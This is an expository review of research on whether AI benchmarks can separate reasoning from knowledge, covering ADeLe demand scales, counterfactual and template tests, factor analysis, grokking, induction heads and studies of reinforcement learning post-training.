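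The high-stage language could also come from pretraining. Kohlberg's dilemmas and stages are in many textbooks, often with sample answers for each stage. The same is true of other classic tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the tasks psychologists use to test whether someone understands another person's false beliefs. Large models passed the original version of a task about what one character thinks another believes, but did not always pass reworded versions.

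These tests have some validity for people because people usually develop vocabulary and reasoning together. Someone who talks fluently about weighing systems of values has probably spent years weighing them. A language model can learn the vocabulary directly from text, perhaps without the reasoning, so evidence that a test works for people doesn't automatically apply to models.

Better agreement between human and machine raters wouldn't solve the problem. In *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences* (2025), GPT-4o scored sentence completions for ego development and agreed well with experts (a weighted kappa of 0.78). This is useful for scoring many human texts, but a model that can recognize the features experts look for can probably produce them too.

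A model may well be capable of the high-level reasoning its words suggest, but the words alone don't show that it is. Tests that use problems with a right answer, reworded tasks or pairs like those of Li and colleagues are harder to pass by imitation.

### Ranking tasks by how much help a model needs

Budagam, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Prompting Taxonomy*, avoid the problem of style by using tasks that mostly have checkable answers. They try up to five kinds of prompt on each question, in this order:

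1. Tell the model what role to play.
2. Tell it to think step by step.
3. Show it three worked examples.
4. Break the problem into smaller ones.
5. Add relevant knowledge, which another model has written.

The score is the number of the first prompt that works, with a penalty if none does. On GSM8K, GPT-4o averaged 1.71 and the much smaller Mistral 7B averaged 5.11.

This hierarchy is very different from the MHC, despite the similar name. Budagam and colleagues ranked the prompts using human judgement and Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals that runs from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. A task's rank also depends on the model, so GSM8K is easy for GPT-4o and hard for Mistral 7B, whereas a task's order in the MHC is the same for everyone. They measure something closer to support, and Fischer would have recognized the difference between what a model can do alone and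 what it can do with worked examples.

The method is flawed, though, because the model gets a new attempt with every prompt until it is right. On BoolQ, a test made up of true-or-false questions, five guesses would include a right answer about 97% of the time. The seven models scored between 97% and 99.9%. They needed fewer prompts than guessing would take, so they weren't only guessing, but the success rates are almost meaningless. Giving every model the same number of attempts with each kind of prompt would separate the effect of help from the effect of trying again.

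### Has anyone used the MHC itself?

No published study seems to have scored a language model with the MHC or with Dawson's Lectical Assessment System. None of the studies above sort their questions by how many times a model must coordinate lower actions, so they can't show whether a model improved specifically at coordination.

The closest attempt is probably *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025), which proposes a hierarchy of levels of understanding an algorithm. Reid and Vempala tested the hierarchy on undergraduate and graduate students before applying it to successive generations of GPT, and found similarities and differences between the models and the students. Testing it on people first is an advantage, but the hierarchy measures depth of understanding, which is not the same as order of complexity.

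*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses other theories of complexity to score decision scenarios that models write. Its most useful idea is that researchers should compare models only after confirming that the scoring works. By that standard, it was too early to rank 29 models by Kegan's stages.

The MHC test would be the more informative of the two missing tests, because researchers can easily write new laundry problems that no model has seen. AI researchers have developed their own scales for what a question demands, such as ADeLe, but these rate how much of each ability the question requires rather than how many coordinations.

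## How far can existing AI tests separate reasoning from knowledge?

Existing AI tests can show that one model reasons better than another without knowing more, and the better tests make memorized answers an unlikely explanation. But they can't show whether the stronger model's reasoning has been reorganized. Most of them grade questions mainly by difficulty rather than by how the parts of each question fit together.

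ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") probably comes closest to separating reasoning from knowledge. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. ADeLe uses demand levels, which are ratings of how much of a given ability a test question requires.

### How ADeLe works

ADeLe has 18 scales, each from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, measure features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. A separate figure gives the chance that a guess will be wrong.

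Naming the capital of Austria gets a 0 on the logical scale because it takes only memory. Saying which day follows Monday gets a 1, and finding an order for recording seven albums that meets five conditions gets a 4. A question about string theory could get a 5 for knowledge of natural sciences and a 0 for logic.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Rating them all on every scale would take one person roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours at the pace they report for human raters, so they had GPT-4o do it. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, with an average of 0.86 on an agreement index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rating rules as the researchers intended, but it doesn't show that the rules measure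 the right thing.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the share of right answers at each level, and the model's ability is the level where the curve reaches 50%. For example, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

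This is an advantage over an average score. It also makes a model's measured ability independent of which other models took the test, unlike most psychometric methods.

But the abilities are less separate than they look. Because ties count, a competition problem rated 4 for logic, quantities and mathematical knowledge belongs to three curves, and a wrong answer lowers all three. High abilities are also hard to estimate. On some scales, the best models got more than half the level 5 questions right, so their estimated ability is above 5, where the test has no separate levels. The estimate then depends heavily on an assumption that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, which gets half the total weight when the curve is fitted. Models have improved a lot since this study, so estimates of their abilities would rely even more on extrapolation.

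### Knowledge followed size, reasoning followed written reasoning

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge scores depended mostly on the number of parameters. Scores for logic, quantities, abstraction and understanding other people's minds rose most in models trained to reason at length before answering, even when these were small. The difference was large enough to affect total scores:

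| Model | Parameters (billions) | Trained to reason at length | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11 | No | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | No | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 7 | Yes | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 32 | Yes | 74.8% |

This is good evidence that models do not improve along a single dimension. If they did, the larger model would have been ahead in both knowledge and reasoning.

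It is much weaker evidence of reorganization. The models that reason at length could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the others could write only 2,000. Room to reason in writing is a form of support, and Fischer's work suggests that people also perform at a higher level with more support. DeepSeek also trained the small models on the written reasoning of a much larger one, so they may have learned many practised procedures, which would count as accumulation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same model with different token limits, and before and after this training.

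### Can the ratings predict success?

If the ratings describe what makes questions hard for a model, they should predict which new questions it will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model, using only the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing wrong. They measured its predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Predicting at random scores 0.5 and predicting perfectly scores 1.

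The average was 0.84 for questions from tasks the program had seen, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks but got only 0.69 on new benchmarks. So the ratings capture something that carries over to unfamiliar tests.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

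It is also unclear how much of this success comes from separating reasoning and knowledge. Given only volume, atypicality and the chance of guessing wrong, the program still scored 0.81 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) compare the 18 scales with a single rating of each question's difficulty. In the hardest test of prediction, the scales scored 0.75 and the single rating 0.70, so a plain estimate of difficulty provides most of the scales' predictive power.

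### What "reasoning" benchmarks require

The ratings are more useful for finding out what a benchmark measures. The supplement covers 12 benchmarks that researchers have cited as evidence that language models can or cannot reason, including these:

| Benchmark | Typical level for logic and quantities | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Low | Elementary |
| MATH500 | 2–3 | Some formal mathematics |
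| GPQA | About 3 | Expert science |
| OlymMATH, easy half | About 3 | Advanced mathematics |
| OlymMATH, hard half | About 4 | Advanced mathematics |
| USAMO 2025 | 4–5 | Advanced mathematics |

One of DeepSeek's small models scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. A researcher could argue that the model reasons or that it doesn't, depending on which score they cite. Zhou and colleagues prefer to ask how much a model reasons, and put both results on one curve.

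GPQA is a set of science questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. It mainly requires expert knowledge, although developers often report it as a test of reasoning. Its "Diamond" subset is harder, but mostly not because it requires more reasoning. A higher GPQA score could therefore come largely from accumulated knowledge.

The table also shows why reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate on the most difficult problems. The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems were new when researchers gave them to models, and only one model scored above 20%. But the problems required about as much mathematical knowledge as reasoning, so we can't tell from the low scores alone which the models lacked. A test of advanced reasoning would need hard problems that require little knowledge, and few benchmarks have many of those.

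### Long questions and familiar questions

ADeLe uses a volume scale to account for questions that chain several tasks together. If a question contains ten simple sums and counts as right only if all ten answers are right, there are more chances to make a mistake, but the question requires no more mathematical ability than a single sum. Zhou and colleagues therefore give it a higher volume rating and the same quantitative rating as a single sum.

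Volume measures the time a competent person would need, and each level covers ten times as long as the one before. It resembles Commons's horizontal complexity, which also grows when someone repeats the same simple action. But a high volume rating does not mean that a question is only a chain of simple steps, because a long proof also gets a high rating, even if every step depends on how earlier ones fit together. Volume is most useful for comparing questions that have the same reasoning demands but differ in length.

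Atypicality rates how unlikely a model is to have already seen the question. "What is 2 + 2?" gets a 0. Adding a particular 16-digit number to a particular 17-digit number gets a 3, because the task is familiar but that sum is rare. Designing 20 racing circuits in the shapes of constellations gets a 5.

ADeLe's atypicality ratings help separate reasoning from memory, because success on rare questions is harder to explain by memorization. But GPT-4o assigns these ratings from the question alone, without searching the training data. All of ADeLe's questions come from public benchmarks, and some base models can reproduce large parts of such benchmarks word for word. An unusual question can leak into training data as easily as an ordinary one, and its high atypicality rating would then be misleading.

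### Are the levels different in kind?

The levels of the MHC depend on how a task's parts fit together, while ADeLe's depend on how few people could do the task. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Zhou and colleagues use this rule to make the scales comparable, so that a 4 for knowledge is about as demanding as a 4 for logic. They did not test the questions on large samples of people, and some of their examples fit the rule poorly. For instance, Newton's laws of motion are at level 3, but probably more than one adult in 100 remembers them.

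The knowledge levels explicitly differ by degree, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate school at level 5. The logical levels seem to differ more in kind. Simple "all" and "some" statements appear at level 2, several linked statements with negations at level 3, and nested conditions at level 5. But adding premises also raises the level, and this may only make a problem longer.

One of the level 1 examples shows how far the logical scale can be from the MHC. It asks for the standard deviation of six numbers, a measure of how spread out they are. Finding it requires subtracting the average from each number, squaring the differences and then adding them. Adding before squaring always gives 0, so the sequence matters and the task is a coordination. Yet the logical scale puts it at the same level as naming the day after Monday. This makes sense for ADeLe, because the steps are routine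 and the calculation also gets a rating for quantities, but it means that a task's logical level is not its order in the MHC.

Zhou and colleagues fit smooth curves through the levels and treated level 4 as twice as demanding as level 2. They did not look for item gaps or for groups of questions that become easier together. ADeLe can therefore show that a model has moved from level 3 to level 4 in logic while its knowledge stayed at level 4, but not whether the model improved through reorganization or steady practice.

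### Changing the numbers or the rules

Other researchers have tried to rule out memorized answers by changing questions instead of rating them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse than on the originals, as one would expect if they had memorized some of the original problems, but GPT-4o, then one of the best models, did almost as well.

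Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. Remarks like this lowered one small model's score by about 65 percentage points. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length, fell by 17.5 points.

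These results are from 2024 and shouldn't be used as evidence about current models. By 2025, near-perfect scores on GSM8K were common. In ADeLe, models that reason at length were clearly better at picking out relevant information, as the kiwi problem requires.

A template test mainly rules out that a model has stored the answer to one particular question. The model could still have practised that type of question so often that it can fill in any numbers, which would still be accumulated knowledge. *GSM-Symbolic* also included longer versions with one or two extra conditions, and scores usually fell as conditions were added. The models may have failed to coordinate the conditions, or they may just have had more chances to make a mistake.

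Counterfactual tests go further by changing a rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked models to add in unusual number systems. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 27 + 62 makes 100: 7 and 2 make nine, which is written 0 with 1 to carry, and the same happens in the next column. Someone who understands carrying only needs to carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit sums in ordinary base 10 but made many mistakes in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, even though the procedure is the same. This suggests its success depended partly on how often it had seen similar sums.

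Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule. These questions work like component items because they show that a failure on the full task is not just a misunderstanding of the instructions.

But a failure on a counterfactual task doesn't prove that the model lacks the structure. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, because they have to suppress a strong habit of using base 10. Success is more informative than failure here, especially if the changed rule is so unusual that the model is unlikely to have practised it.

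### A ladder of legal tasks

A test can also supply all the knowledge a model needs and then make the reasoning harder in stages. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) does this with American trade secret law. Each question describes a current case and an earlier one, with four facts in each. The models have to decide which differences would justify a different outcome.

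There are three tasks:

1. Find the differences that make the earlier case a poor guide to the current one.
2. Take one such difference and decide whether a lawyer could emphasize it, and whether the other side could downplay it.
3. Find every difference that a lawyer could emphasize and the other side could not downplay.

For the second and third tasks, the models get a diagram showing which facts support which legal arguments, and how strongly. Weak support does not count if a fact on the other side strongly affects the same argument. The prompt defines these rules, and a program generates the cases and the correct answers, so a model needs little legal knowledge and cannot have memorized the answers.

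Zhang and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on 253 questions per task. The last column of this table is a calculation of how often each model would complete the third task if that took four separate judgements of the kind in the second, and nothing else went wrong:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3 if it were four Task 2 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% | 72% |
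| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 100% | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3, without written reasoning | 100% | 30% | 0% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the collapse on the third task as a failure to integrate several steps of reasoning. For Qwen3, the accumulation of small errors is a simpler explanation, and it is enough. The third task repeats the second for every difference, and an answer counts as right only if the whole list is right. By the MHC's rules, this is mostly chaining. The model must find the differences before it can judge them, but finding them is the easier task, so combining the two does not raise the task's order.

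Chaining can't explain GPT-5's result so easily. Each case has four facts, so there can be at most eight differences. Eight independent judgements, each with 92% accuracy, would give a score of 52%, more than twice GPT-5's actual score. GPT-5 may have trouble keeping track of the whole analysis. But the program generated separate questions for each task, and those for the third may have been harder. GPT-5 may also have consistently misjudged one kind of difference that came up in most cases. Scoring each difference separately would help show which explanation is right.

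The two versions of Qwen3 make a more useful comparison because they have the same number of parameters. Both got everything right on the first task, but the version that reasons in writing did far better on the second. The prompt supplied the rules, so the difference is unlikely to come from legal knowledge. As with ADeLe, it could come from being able to write more, different training, or both.

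The length of a model's reasoning isn't a measure of its quality. GPT-5 wrote 45% more on the Task 2 questions it got wrong than on those it got right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models get stuck in unproductive loops, but harder questions probably also take more writing and lead to more mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, wrote slightly less when it was wrong.

### One general factor

The tests described so far rely on someone deciding in advance what a question requires. Factor analysis instead tries to infer the underlying abilities from how test scores correlate across models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, scores should correlate more strongly between two reasoning tests, or between two knowledge tests, than between one of each.

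In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for this pattern in the scores of 591 public models on 12 tests. They expected four groups: reasoning with unfamiliar problems, specialist knowledge, reading, and mathematical knowledge. That statistical model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with one general factor and a weaker factor that combined knowledge and reading did fit. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40% to 50% usually found in people.

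The three reasoning tests did not all correlate strongly with one another. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, correlated at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics problems, another of the three. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at 0.83 to 0.86 with the knowledge tests. This could mean that reasoning and knowledge are inseparable in these models, but it seems at least as likely that HellaSwag was wrongly classed as a reasoning test.

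A general factor can also appear without a general ability, since it may mostly reflect model size, as Kearns found for analyses of this kind. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters.

The knowledge and reading factor contains only what is left after the general factor has been removed. This probably explains why it correlated with model size at only 0.11, even though ADeLe found that knowledge increases with model size. All the knowledge tests also depended strongly on the general factor, so most of the effect of size on knowledge had probably gone into that factor.

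Ilić and Gignac ask whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise from training. Gignac had previously defined artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete new tasks, and suggested that language models might show only achievement. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave the question open and call the factor "artificial general ability".

These data can't show whether high scores reflect achievement or intelligence, because the tests were public and the models' training data mostly unknown, so nobody can say which questions were new to which model. A model that had practised all the questions and one that could work them all out would both score highly on every test. Achievement is close to accumulated knowledge, but intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new problems, is not the same as forming new reasoning structures, because a model might solve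 new problems with a method it has had for a long time.

The results also depend on which models and tests are in the sample. Zhou and colleagues point out that an earlier factor analysis of language models found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a different structure soon afterwards. Zhou and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different models, but the tests differed too.

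Factor analysis is likely to miss the first model with a new ability, because one model among 591 barely affects the correlations. A search for hidden groups across all public models is likely to miss it too.

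## Do models acquire new reasoning structures during training?

Small networks acquire new reasoning structures during training, and researchers have looked inside some of these networks to see what changed. It is less clear whether large models do. Reinforcement learning can teach large models to combine skills they already have, but mostly when the training tasks require combining skills and they already get a few of those tasks right. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the training, because they then know what the model could have memorized.

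### Grokking

A network can memorize its training examples and then, long afterwards, start to get new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) studies how it happens in a one-layer Transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

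Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer c. Each comparison gives a score:

cos(2πk(a + b - c) / 113)

The right answer scores 1 for every k, but a wrong answer can score almost as much for a single k, so the network combines the scores from five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14 but -0.99 with k = 35. Removing any of these five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

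Once the researchers knew the network's method, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier points in training. One measure, restricted loss, is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the new method improves. The other, excluded loss, is the error on the training questions when the network can't use those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

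| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorizes the training answers | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | The new method gradually forms | Still low |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorized answers disappear | Suddenly rises |

The new method had therefore been forming for 8,000 passes before the test score jumped. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, seems to drive the change, because the general method works with smaller parameters than memorization does. Without this rule or a similar one, the network did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation in which a memorizing circuit competes with a general one, and notes that this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network loses the general solution after learning it.

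This would be very useful for monitoring if the hidden measures were available in advance, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after reverse-engineering the finished network, which took a lot of manual work. They also acknowledge that the measures don't predict when the leap will happen.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls grokking a transition from rote memorization to principled understanding. That description seems fair, but the network seems to have learned the parts of its method and how to combine them at the same time, which isn't quite reorganization. Nothing suggests that it could already turn numbers into angles and add them before it learned to combine the two steps. The model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on made-up facts is a better example of reorganization, because it had already stored the individual facts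 when it began to combine them.

### Induction heads

Language models acquire a structure of this kind, the induction head, early in pretraining. An attention head is a component of a Transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If an article has mentioned "Dr Okafor" and the latest word is "Dr", the head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. First, a head in an earlier layer labels each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" gets the label "Dr". The induction head then finds the word labelled "Dr" and copies it.

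*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a short window of training, when models also get much better at using earlier text. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and the same pattern appeared in some small models trained on different text.

After the change, the models also got worse at predicting the next word when the current word had appeared earlier with a different word after it. For example, a model that had read "Dr Okafor" became less likely to predict "Lindqvist" after a later "Dr". This resembles the children who start to fail some balance-scale problems when they adopt a more advanced rule, and it is hard to explain by better memory alone.

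Induction heads may form suddenly because they depend on three subcircuits working together. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) identified these subcircuits in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by holding parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training. Even if each subcircuit develops steadily, the head's strength could rise sharply late in training. As a rough illustration, suppose the head's strength is the product of the three. The head has only 12.5% of its final strength when each subcircuit is half complete, and 73% when each is 90% complete.

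The timing of induction head formation is fairly predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple equation that predicted when the heads would form from the amount of text per training step and the length of each passage, regardless of model size. Their formation also depended on how often and how reliably pairs of words repeated in the training text. But researchers found this equation after seeing induction heads form in many models, so they would not have had one for an ability appearing for the first time.

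### The local learning coefficient

In both cases, researchers had to know which mechanism to look for. The local learning coefficient might let them detect that something has changed even when they don't know this. It measures how many of a model's parameters, or combinations of them, need to have precise values for the model to perform as well as it does.

If a model has two parameters, x and y, and its error is x² + y², both must be close to zero for the error to be small. The settings with an error below some small limit form a disc, and lowering the limit by a factor of 100 makes the disc's area 100 times smaller. If the error is just x², y doesn't matter, and the same reduction makes the area only 10 times smaller. In general, the volume of settings below the limit shrinks roughly as limit^λ, where λ is the coefficient, which is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A lower coefficient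 means a simpler solution, in the sense that more changes to the parameters don't affect the error.

Real networks have far fewer effective parameters than total parameters. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the estimated coefficient for a small language model with 3.36 million parameters was a tiny fraction of its parameter count, and it was similar across ten separate training runs.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used changes in the coefficient to divide training into stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages of a small language model:

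1. It learns common pairs of tokens.
2. It learns longer patterns, some of them with gaps.
3. Heads that look at the previous token begin to form.
4. Induction heads begin to form.
5. Something else changes, but researchers have not determined what.

The first two stages are accumulation. The fourth looks like reorganization, because induction heads use the output of the previous-token heads. The coefficient marked both kinds of change, so researchers can use it to find when a change happens, but they have to examine the model to identify which kind it is. Even then the answer can be unclear, as it was for the fifth stage.

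The coefficient may also help explain grokking. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), when two solutions fit the training data about equally well, the theory predicts that learning will favour the one with the lower coefficient, and that this advantage grows with the amount of data. But as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, an idealization, and not for the step-by-step adjustments developers use to train models. Researchers have tracked the jumps mostly in small networks.

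They have since applied the coefficient and related measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that this earlier work had no independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against. In small models, the estimates can be checked against induction heads.

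### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what is there?

Pretraining gives a model many abilities at once, so researchers often study post-training when they want to see one new combination appear. The usual post-training method for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that they couldn't solve before. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 1 - 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, it may just have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

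Yue and colleagues found this in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning when given 128 attempts at each. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved.

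A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result on these problems. They also argued that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but that analysis covered only two problems.

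The larger weakness is that pass@k combines gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, so the average hid the gain. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses depend on the base model's most common answer. Training helps when that answer is right, but it can eliminate the right answer when the most common one is wrong and the right one appears only occasionally.

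Yue and colleagues are therefore right that training often narrows what a model can solve, but a falling pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. Other evidence still supports their view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model produced but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic.

### Teaching a model to nest functions

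To test for a new skill, researchers need one that the model clearly lacks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented names such as "func_16" for 25 functions that change strings of letters, such as by removing repeated neighbouring letters or doubling every letter. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to apply each function from its name alone. Then they used reinforcement learning to train different versions of the model on single functions (Level 1), one function inside another (Level 2), or both. They tested each version on combinations of functions that it had never practised combining.

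| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The first row is the most informative. If a model gets 90% of single functions right and its only problem is occasional slips, it should get about 0.9² = 81% of pairs right, but this model got fewer than 25%. This is evidence against the explanation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at each existing step, which lets it solve longer problems. Raising the success rate per step from 70% to 95% does raise success on ten steps from 3% to 60%, but this effect can't explain why a model that is good at single functions fails at two.

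The mistakes also changed after training on pairs. Beforehand, more than half of the answers to Level 3 problems ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. Afterwards, no answers ignored it, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the answers, so some classifications may be wrong. On hard problems, the trained model's lead also grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. At Level 5, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

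The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on nested string functions raised the success rate on three-number problems from 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

Yuan and colleagues concede that their tasks are artificial. Another problem is that Llama had probably already been trained on a lot of program code, which is full of nested functions. The first round of training used only single functions and may have biased the model toward applying just one. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions might have partly restored an old skill instead of creating a new one.

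### What the 2026 follow-ups found

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic on disguised numbers. They taught it to solve problems by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random, and then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems:

| Methods taught | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
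| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods improved mainly by learning which one suited each type of problem. The gain was large, but choosing between two methods doesn't combine them, so it isn't reorganization.

In another experiment, each problem had several parts, and each part after the first required the answer to the one before it. If the model had already seen two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could do each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is in tension with Yuan's result.

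One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. If a solution needs five steps and the model has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each, it will find all five about once in 100,000 attempts. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to learning combinations. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes got right, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started at three parts. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that new behaviour is most likely on tasks at the edge of what the base model can do.

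*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) trained a model from scratch, so that everything it had seen was known. The model first learned single rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, it was given longer strings and a limit on how much it could write, so it could not solve the hardest problems by applying one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts by inventing valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

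This worked only when the pretraining data contained sequences of shortening steps. The same number of steps scattered among others was not enough. In this case, what came later depended on the right kind of accumulation, much as Rumelhart and Norman suggested it does for people.

A shortcut like "bae" to "a" could be just another memorized rule, and the base model might not have needed it if it had more room to write. A second experiment partly addresses the concern about memorization. Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits and applied its shortcuts to new variable names. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

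### Longer problems or new structure?

A model that learns to solve longer problems may not be combining anything in a new way. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of task: repeating one operation, switching between operations, and splitting a task into branches whose results the model must merge. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on whole tasks. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but often helped little with whole tasks, while training on whole tasks improved both. The contrast was greatest for tasks with branches, where both versions handled single operations almost perfectly but the version trained only on those operations soon fell to near zero on the whole task.

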